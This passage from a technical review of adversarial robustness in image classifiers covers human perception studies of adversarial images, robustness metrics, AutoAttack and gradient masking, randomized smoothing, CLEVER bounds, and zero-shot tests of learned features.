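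### Changes found with robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects on people when they used adversarially trained networks to make the images. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. They generated the perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with versions adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

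The main tests allowed perturbations with an L2 length of up to 30. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, that is a root-mean-square change of about 20/255 per color value. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People can still recognize the object in a photograph after random noise of length 30 is added.

Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at this length. When the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Random guesses among nine categories would also miss the original 89 percent of the time, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether people saw a different animal or none.

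The targeted version of the experiment gave clearer results. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Moving the photograph the same distance towards a real picture of the target had no such effect. People also chose the target when the perturbations were added to unrelated pictures from the internet (55 percent of the time) and to random noise (70 percent).

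The second robust network, which served as a fair comparison with people, was disrupted as much as they were by perturbations about half as large. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that people with more time might resist attacks because feedback connections in the brain correct the first impression. Any such protection doesn't seem to work against these images, at least within 800 milliseconds.

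Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between categories "wormholes" and describe them as disruptions of human perception. But if human judgment defines the true class, these perturbations change it, and a network that changes its label to match is right. By that standard, the experiment shows that the smallest perturbation that changes the true class is often less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs. The 60 percent success rate also suggests that a given photograph doesn't have every other category nearby.

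In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, three people correctly classified an average of about 64 percent of the attacked images that had fooled the network at a perturbation size of 8/255. If they also got all the other images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5 percent, compared with the network's 73.7 percent.

Bartoldson and colleagues then removed the images that no longer clearly showed their original class. They kept an image if at least two of the four labellers, one of which was GPT-4, named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The estimate for people rose from 90.5 to 96.5 percent, and the network's score rose to 79.5 percent. The gap stayed at 17 points, so unclear images help explain why neither reaches 100 percent but not why the network does worse than people. However, the attack was aimed at the network,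 so 90.5 percent isn't a robust accuracy for people. An attack aimed at people would probably lower it.

### Guessing the label of an unrecognizable image

Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using five sets of adversarial images. In most of them, people had to guess which label a machine had given each picture. Dujmović and colleagues later recalculated the average agreement with the network:

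| Images | Options | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | Eight images to match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | Two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
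| 3D objects with altered textures | Two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance in every row. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" instead of using the guessing game, agreement was almost unchanged, at 10.0 percent with 48 labels to choose from.

The original paper made the agreement look stronger by emphasizing the share of *people* who beat chance, which was about 90 percent with 48 labels. Matching the network on two of the 48 images was enough to count as beating chance, and half of those who matched on one were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would count as beating chance. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

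Dujmović and colleagues then varied the answer options. They showed 200 people ten of the evolved patterns, with four labels to choose from for each. One group got the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. The other group got the network's label and three alternatives that shared a visible feature with the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

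The researchers chose these alternatives by eye, and their difficulty can raise or lower agreement. But the network had the same alternatives among its 1,000 classes and still gave its own label more than 99 percent confidence. People could narrow a picture down to things that are orange and curved, while the network assigned nearly all its confidence to one class based on the same features.

The choice of pictures mattered as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several patterns for each class, and when Dujmović and colleagues replaced the most convincing with the least convincing, agreement dropped from well above chance to below it. Dujmović's group also made new images resembling television static for AlexNet and ResNet-18 and asked people which of three showed a given object. Agreement was at chance, and no single image did reliably better.

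The last experiment used 20 images that ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. When the alternative labels were hard to rule out, two networks agreed on an image more than 90 percent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 percent of the time. People agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the networks. A label that transfers between networks therefore may not reflect anything that people see as evidence for that class.

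Zhou and Firestone argue that a classifier that has to name the best match can't express a distinction that people make easily. A cloud can look *like* a dog without anyone thinking that it *is* a dog. Their argument is a fair defence of the classifier's choice of label, but not of its high confidence in that label.

### Images on which two networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, removed this constraint by letting both people and networks reject every class. They also found a way to search for errors without knowing the true class. If two networks give incompatible answers for the same image, at least one must be wrong.

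To make such an image for networks *A* and *B* and the digits 3 and 7, the search starts from random noise and maximizes

the smallest of p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7) and 1 − p_B(3).

The score is high only if network *A* detects a 3 and no 7 while network *B* detects a 7 and no 3. If the values for these four conditions are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is the lowest of them, 0.7, which is just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. They replaced softmax with a separate probability for each class, so a network could detect several classes or none. People rated the presence of each class from 0 to 100 percent, and their ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

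To compare nine MNIST models, thirty people rated 720 of these controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. To compare seven CIFAR-10 models, another 60 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. These 60 were split into two groups that saw different controversial images. Each model's score was the correlation between its ratings and a person's, averaged over people. For comparison, the researchers measured how well the average of the other participants' ratings predicted each person's.

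When both networks in a pair were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no object, even when one of the networks had been trained on many non-digit images. When one of the two MNIST models was generative, people usually saw the digit that model assigned to the image. The best predictor of people's ratings on MNIST was ABS, which learns a separate generative model for each digit. On CIFAR-10 it was JEM-20, which learns both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are. Adversarially trained networks were the next best predictors on CIFAR-10, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as JEM-20.

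No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did, and how the models ranked depended on the images. Ordinary classifiers matched people's ratings of ordinary digits better than ABS did. In the MNIST labelling study by Tramèr and colleagues, ABS also agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may involve some generative modelling, but their results don't show that a generative model has humanlike boundaries everywhere.

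### Model metamers

Two physically different mixtures of light can look exactly the same colour. Psychologists call such pairs metamers and use them to work out what a sensory system ignores. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to neural networks. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer of the network.

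The search for a metamer starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer match those of the photograph. Every later layer then matches too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. The technique resembles the image matching of Jacobsen and colleagues, but starting from noise doesn't steer the result towards a different object. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still recognize the object in the metamer.

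About 20 people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. For ten ImageNet networks, people's accuracy fell as the metamers came from later layers, and at the last layers it was close to the roughly 6 percent expected from guessing. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Networks for recognizing spoken words had the same weakness, and their metamers sounded like noise.

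Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognize, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Even so, metamers from the last layers remained harder to recognize than photographs in every network.

A network's robustness to small changes was a poor predictor of how well people recognized its metamers. Across 26 networks, the two had a correlation of 0.73 for metamers from the last layer, but mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust variants of AlexNet. One smooths out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognized metamers from the first much more often.

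Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers too, and people did best on the metamers that other networks also recognized. So much of what a network ignores seems specific to that network. The nearly blank SPOOK images were also specific to one encoder.

People might have blind spots that no network or other person shares. Feather and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, because changes in training and design reduced the networks' individual blind spots. That shows a recognition system can have fewer blind spots, but it doesn't show how common they are in people. A direct test would require matching the activations in someone's brain, which nobody can do. *MAME* proposes using people's perceptual responses to guide the search for metamers instead.

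### Boundaries that differ from person to person

Most of these studies average over participants, as if everyone had the same boundaries. However, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images along networks' decision boundaries and found that people's answers to them varied widely. They then adapted models to individual participants and used those models to make images that steered two people towards different answers.

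*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applied the same kind of sampling to facial expressions. People also disagreed about faces that were ambiguous to the networks, and further training on individuals' answers helped the networks account for differences between people.

People and a network can't agree at every point on the network's boundary, since many adversarial examples look like ordinary photographs to everyone. The agreement must depend on which boundary points the algorithm selects.

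The results also complicate the idea of an oracle, because an image has no single true class when two people reliably see different classes in it. A network's label can then be right for one person and wrong for another. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem for edited digits with their 70 percent rule, which excludes such images, whereas Wei and colleagues study them.

### Differences of degree and differences in kind

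People and networks differ partly in how sensitive they are to small changes. Some perturbations that fool many networks also influence people in the same direction, but far more weakly. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the perturbation sizes that people and networks needed differed by only about a factor of two, as measured with perturbations made for another network. Nobody knows what the ratio would be if a search could target a person as directly as it can target a network.

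Ordinary networks also differ from people in the directions in which their decision boundaries lie. An ordinary network's perturbation had almost no effect on what people saw, even at an L2 length of 30, which is hundreds of times what a direct attack on such a network needs. A robust network's perturbation of the same length redirected most of people's answers, so the ordinary network's perturbation failed because of its direction rather than its length.

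Humans and networks also seem to differ in kind, not just in degree, in how they respond to images without a recognizable object. Forced choice explains some of this difference, but in Golan and colleagues' experiments the networks could reject every class and still assigned object classes to images in which people saw no object. Metamers show that a network can also treat such an image as almost identical to a photograph, even in the activations of an inner layer.

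Adversarial training reduced both differences, so neither has to be permanent. The experiments also tested only how people react to images that exploit a network. If researchers could search for images that exploit a person and show those to networks, they might find human errors that networks don't share.

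## Measuring vulnerability by searching the space of images

One adversarial example shows that a network can fail, but not how often it fails or how small a change can make it fail. To compare networks, researchers run the same search on many images and summarize the results in a few numbers.

### Robust accuracy at every radius

Let ρ(*x*) be the distance from a test image *x* to the nearest image that the network labels differently. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which ρ(*x*) is greater than ε. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises. An attack limited to a fixed radius estimates one point on this curve. A minimum-norm attack estimates ρ(*x*) for each image, and therefore the whole curve. The area under the curve is the average of ρ(*x*) over the test images, with mislabelled images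 counted as zero.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two summaries of these distances:

- *Adversarial frequency* is the share of images with ρ(*x*) ≤ ε.
- *Adversarial severity* is the average of ρ(*x*) over those images only. A smaller value is worse, because it means that the adversarial examples are closer.

They used L-infinity distances and an ε of 20/255. Suppose two networks label the same five images correctly, with these distances in steps of 1/255:

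| | Distances for the five images | Frequency at 20 | Severity at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 15, 16, 17, 30, 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Network B | 2, 25, 30, 30, 40 | 20% | 2 |

Network B fails less often, but a tiny change is enough to cause its one failure. The ranking by robust accuracy depends on the radius. At a radius of 10, network A scores 100 percent and B scores 80, while at 20, A scores 40 percent and B still scores 80.

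Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important measure and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. When frequencies differ, severity can mislead. If further training moved network A's third distance from 17 to 21, its severity would fall from 16 to 15.5, which looks worse although the network has improved. *Adversarial sparsity*, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports alongside robust accuracy, also measures how close the successful attack points are.

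All these measures need a value for ρ(*x*), which usually comes from an attack that overestimates it. Bastani and colleagues wrote the exact problem as a set of linear constraints, with two options for each ReLU unit: it passes its input on or outputs zero. Trying every combination of these options would take too long, so they searched only the region containing the original image in which the network is linear.

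They also trained an MNIST network further on adversarial examples from the L-BFGS search. The new network was more robust than the old one when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with their own method. A network can therefore learn to resist one attack without moving its decision boundary away from the images.

### Four attacks instead of one

For years, most papers measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many overestimates of robust accuracy to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the training loss.

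Their version, APGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 percent of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and restarts from the best image so far. They also replaced the training loss with a ratio of logits:

−(true class's logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 5, 4 and 1 and the true class has the logit 5, the ratio is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio, but it would make the gradient of the training loss round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

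AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the training loss.
- APGD with a targeted form of the logit ratio, aimed at nine other classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses the gradients of the logits.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random tries and uses the network's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

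### How a defence can hide its gradients

The table shows robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 defences in that test, at a budget of about 8/255. Each row is named after the defence's first author. The Madry network uses standard adversarial training.

| Defence | Original paper | APGD, training loss | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, 2018 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
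| Atzmon, 2019 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao, 2020 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang, 2020 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the Pang network, changing only the attack's loss lowered measured robust accuracy from 89.48 percent to zero. Attacks using the training loss had missed existing adversarial examples because that loss had almost no gradient pointing to them. The Atzmon network had the same problem, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more accurate. On the Xiao network, FAB failed on every image, while the gradient-free attack did best.

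Researchers call this effect gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, and it can arise unintentionally. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists several causes. Rounding and other non-differentiable steps leave no usable gradient, random changes to the input make the gradient noisy, and running a network many times in a row can make the gradient vanish or explode. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on the effect.

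One warning sign of gradient obfuscation, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attacks without access to the network's internals succeed where gradient attacks fail, as on the Xiao network. Researchers often check for five such signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still obfuscate gradients.

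Defences with random components need a different attack because each run gives a different gradient, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step. At 8/255, their attacks reduced the robust accuracy of JEM-10, a close relative of the network that best predicted people's ratings of CIFAR-10 images, from the published 47.6 percent to 9.92 percent.

AutoAttack also can't rank networks without adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, notes that the attack pushes nearly all of them below 10 percent accuracy. A smaller budget, or the whole curve of accuracy against budget, could rank them.

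### The best current results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts results from *adaptive* attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence, because new defences might otherwise become specialized in resisting AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard in July 2026 and compared its networks with the most accurate ordinary ones:

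| Dataset and budget | Networks listed | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

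The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Robust accuracy is also lowered by images that the networks mislabel even without an attack. Of the images that the best networks label correctly before an attack, about 80 percent stay correct on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 79 percent on ImageNet at 4/255.

All four leading networks use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies the activations of an already robust network after training. On ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 59.56 to 62.12 percent and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better networks that nobody has submitted.

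Robust networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of identical design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (in the 8/255 group) and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Larger networks and more data may not close the remaining gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent. One reason is that some images altered within the budget no longer show their original class.

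Much less is known about current vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a text model. A model that answers questions about pictures has no fixed list of classes, so its robust accuracy also depends on the questions and on how the test scores the answers. Attacks are also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), running AutoAttack on 1,000 images took 5.4 hours for a single large ImageNet classifier.

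Structural gradient alignment is a proposed faster measure of vulnerability. It computes one gradient per image and checks whether the edges in the gradient line up with the edges in the image, as they tend to in robust networks. Across 38 systems, including five that answer questions about images, it put about 84 percent of pairs of systems in the same order as an attack did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It ranked the five question-answering systems in under two minutes, using ten images.

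This score can help someone choose which models to test first, but it can't replace the test, because it only ranks models within a group and doesn't give the share of images on which a model would fail. Since Wang and colleagues checked the ranking against attacks, it also can't show where those attacks were wrong. Calculating the score requires gradients, which the companies behind the leading commercial models generally don't give to outsiders.

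### What an attack's path reveals

PGD produces an image at every step, and some researchers hope that this path contains information that the final accuracy lacks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the paths of 20-step attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2:

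| Network | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose almost identically along the paths for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't indicate how robust a network is, since their robust accuracy differs by 60 points at an attack budget of 0.2. But the reported paths come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are nearly equally robust. Similar loss curves would be expected there, so this comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

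The gradient directions are better evidence. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Two networks with nearly the same robust accuracy at 0.1 can therefore differ greatly in how steady their gradients are along the path, and steady gradients are not a sign of greater robustness.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks best. But the share of initially correct images whose label hasn't changed by the last step is the accuracy under that attack on those images. The earlier steps add some detail about how quickly labels change, which depends on the step size. The study used one small network design and one simple dataset, so larger networks may behave differently.

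### Proving that no attack can succeed

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, for each image counted as robust, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *Exact* methods can determine for every image whether such a perturbation exists, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

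*Conservative* methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. Many of them calculate, layer by layer, a range that each activation must stay within. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges allows anything from −1 to 1. This imprecision builds up over many layers.

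A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, so when the two are close, the true value is known closely. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network whose designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Accuracy under the attack was 93.96 percent, so the true figure lies between the two. At this budget, though, some edits change the digit that people see, so part of the proven stability consists of invariance errors, in which the network keeps its answer even though the digit has changed.

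### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certified much larger networks by building a new classifier from an existing one. The *smoothed* classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs each noisy copy through the original network and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top class with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B, the smoothed label can't change within an L2 distance of

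*R* = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)].

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the runner-up class has all the remaining probability, as it must with two classes and does in the worst case with more, the formula becomes *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). For σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so the radius is about 1.16.

The proof asks which network with the same *p*_A would be the easiest to fool with a perturbation δ. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) from the image. Moving the image by δ lowers the top class's probability to

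Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 lowers the flat-boundary network's probability from 0.99 to 0.63, and one of length 1.16 lowers it to one half, where the label can change. For any other network that starts at 0.99, the same perturbation leaves the probability at least as high. The formula can't guarantee a larger radius without more information about the network, because the flat-boundary network fails just beyond a radius of 1.16.

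Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on *p*_A that has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. If this bound isn't above one half, the method doesn't certify the image. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

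On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified these shares of test images as both correct and stable, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still have adversarial examples very close to the same images.

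An L2 guarantee is also weak against changes to every pixel. A change of L2 length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by only about 0.003. That is less than one of the 255 brightness steps, while RobustBench allows changes of up to four steps per value on ImageNet.

### Estimating a bound from slopes

CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), tries to estimate a lower bound on how far an image must move before the network itself changes its classification. Suppose the current class's logit is 3 above another class's, and this gap shrinks by at most 2 per unit of distance nearby. Then the other class can't overtake within a distance of 3/2 = 1.5. The difficulty is finding the maximum rate at which the gap can shrink.

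For L2 distances, CLEVER works as follows:

1. Pick random points within a chosen radius of the image and compute the length of the gap's gradient at each one.
2. Divide the points into batches and keep the largest gradient length from each batch.
3. Fit a statistical distribution for maximum values (a reverse Weibull distribution) to these lengths, and read off the upper limit that it implies.
4. Divide the logit gap by this limit. If the result is larger than the chosen radius, report the radius instead.

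Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how the estimate can fail. His example adds a step at the start of a fragile network to round every pixel value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Stored images already consist of such values, so the network is as fragile as before. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at nearly all the random points CLEVER samples, and its estimate wrongly indicates that the label is extremely stable.

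CLEVER's theory applies only to functions whose steepness is bounded, which excludes a staircase with vertical jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The steepness is then bounded, but the ramps can be so narrow that randomly sampled points almost never land on one. Ordinary rounding errors in a computer can have a similar effect. The CLEVER score only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one, and users cannot tell from the score when either problem has occurred.

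Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by replacing a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This deals with the staircase if the person running the test knows it is there. CLEVER is still an estimate rather than a proof, so it can be too high or too low, whereas an attack can only overestimate the distance and a valid proof can only underestimate it.

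### Scores for fooling images and detectors

A search for fooling images has no starting photograph, so distance is not a useful measure. Gupta and colleagues instead report the median confidence across all 1,000 target classes and the *fooling success rate*, which is the share of target classes for which the search succeeds within a fixed number of tries.

Median confidence and success rate can rank searches differently. On ResNet-50, SPOOF had a much higher median confidence than the long search with CPPN patterns but a slightly lower success rate, 96.04 percent compared with 97.12 percent. On AlexNet, the short search with static succeeded for 65.4 percent of classes with a median confidence of only about 26 percent, so a success does not require high confidence. The median also doesn't show how weak the worst results are, because nearly half the classes could have zero confidence without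 changing it.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks familiar images above foreign ones, but a detector in use also needs a threshold. The *false-positive rate at 95 percent recall* is the share of foreign images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, so a lower rate is better.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false-positive rates at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. Suppose one detector scores 90 percent of foreign images below every familiar image and the remaining 10 percent above every familiar image. Its AUROC is 90 percent, and its false-positive rate is 10 percent. A second detector scores all foreign images above the lowest-scoring tenth of familiar images and below the rest. Its AUROC is also 90 percent, but its false-positive rate is 100 percent, because any threshold that accepts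 95 percent of familiar images also accepts every foreign one.

### Averages and the worst case

All these detection scores are averages over a chosen set of images, but an attacker needs only one image. If a test set has 10,000 foreign images, adding one that the detector rates as completely familiar lowers AUROC by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

A larger random sample doesn't help much. If 10,000 random images all get low confidence, one can be 95 percent sure that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images of that kind get high confidence. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them got high confidence, no practical random test would find one, but there would still be about 10⁷²⁹⁸ for a search to find. The CEDA network of Hein and colleagues, for example, looked safe on random noise but not after an attack altered that noise.

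The worst-case confidence in a region is the highest confidence that any image in it receives. The highest confidence found by a search is a lower bound on this maximum. For ordinary networks, searches for fooling images have shown that the maximum over all possible images is close to one for many classes.

An upper limit requires a proof, and the layer-by-layer ranges can provide one. If class *k*'s logit can't exceed *u* anywhere in the region, and every other class *j*'s logit can't fall below *l*ⱼ, the confidence in *k* is at most

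*e*^*u* / (*e*^*u* + the sum of *e*^*l*ⱼ over the other classes).

With ten classes, *u* = 2 and all the lower limits at 0, the confidence can't exceed 0.45. As the region grows, the ranges widen and the upper limit on confidence approaches 1, even if no image in the region gets such high confidence.

Smoothing gives another limit. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that applies to any score between 0 and 1, including a network's confidence in one class. Let *q* be the average confidence over noisy copies of an image. For any other image within an L2 distance *r*, the average over its own noisy copies is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *r*/σ). If σ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the limit is 0.39 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.76 at a distance of 1. For comparison, a plain grey CIFAR-10 image is 27.7 away from a black one. Such limits can rule out confident mistakes close to a particular image, but not across the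 whole space.

### What a good score leaves open

For small changes, all the measures reward a network for keeping its label, so none of them detects invariance errors. The scores also leave other failures possible:

| Measure | What a good score does not rule out |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under attack | Failures that a stronger attack would find, or that need another norm or a larger budget |
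| Adversarial frequency and severity | The same failures, including any just beyond ε |
| Certified accuracy | Failures outside the certified radius, or in the original network if the proof covers only a smoothed one |
| CLEVER score | Adversarial examples closer than the score, if sampled gradients miss the steepest slopes |
| Low fooling success rate or median confidence | Fooling images that a longer search or a different kind of image would produce |
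| AUROC and false-positive rate | Confident errors on images outside the test set, especially ones made to pass the detector |

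## Measuring the learned feature space

Attacks find inputs that a network gets wrong, but they reveal little about what the network has learned. Some researchers have therefore tried to judge vulnerability from a network's features or outputs, for example by checking how it responds to a kind of object absent from its training data.

### Showing a network an unfamiliar class

A child who has never seen a panda might call it a bear with a zebra's colours. Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, reasoned that a network with good general features should describe new objects in a similar way. Their test, Raw Zero-Shot, works as follows for a dataset with *N* classes:

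1. Remove all images of one class and train a network on the other *N* − 1 classes.
2. Show this network every image of the missing class and record its *N* − 1 softmax values for each one.
3. Compute two scores from these values.
4. Repeat the process with each class left out in turn, then average the scores.

The feature space in this test is the output layer, where an image is a point whose coordinates are its softmax values. The *Davies-Bouldin Metric* (DBM) measures how widely the points for the missing class are spread:

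DBM = √[ (1/*n*) · the sum of |*z*ⱼ − *G*|² over all *n* images ].

Here *z*ⱼ is the list of softmax values for image *j*, and *G* is the average of these lists. A low value means that the network responds similarly to all images of pandas.

The *Amalgam Metric* (AM) compares the network with a standard one trained on all *N* classes. For the standard network, the calculation ignores the value for "panda" and rescales the others to sum to one. If *H* and *H′* are the two networks' softmax values added up over all *n* images, then

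AM = (the sum of |*H′* − *H*| over the *N* − 1 classes) / (*N* − 1).

A low value means that the network describes pandas in terms of other animals much as the standard network does.

Suppose a network knows only bears, zebras and birds, and gives these values to four pictures of pandas:

| Image | Bear | Zebra | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
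| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average, *G* | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The squared distances from the average are 0.02, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.04, and the DBM is its square root, 0.2. The column totals, *H*, are 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. If the standard network's totals are 1.8, 1.8 and 0.4, the absolute differences are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and the AM is 1.2/3 = 0.4.

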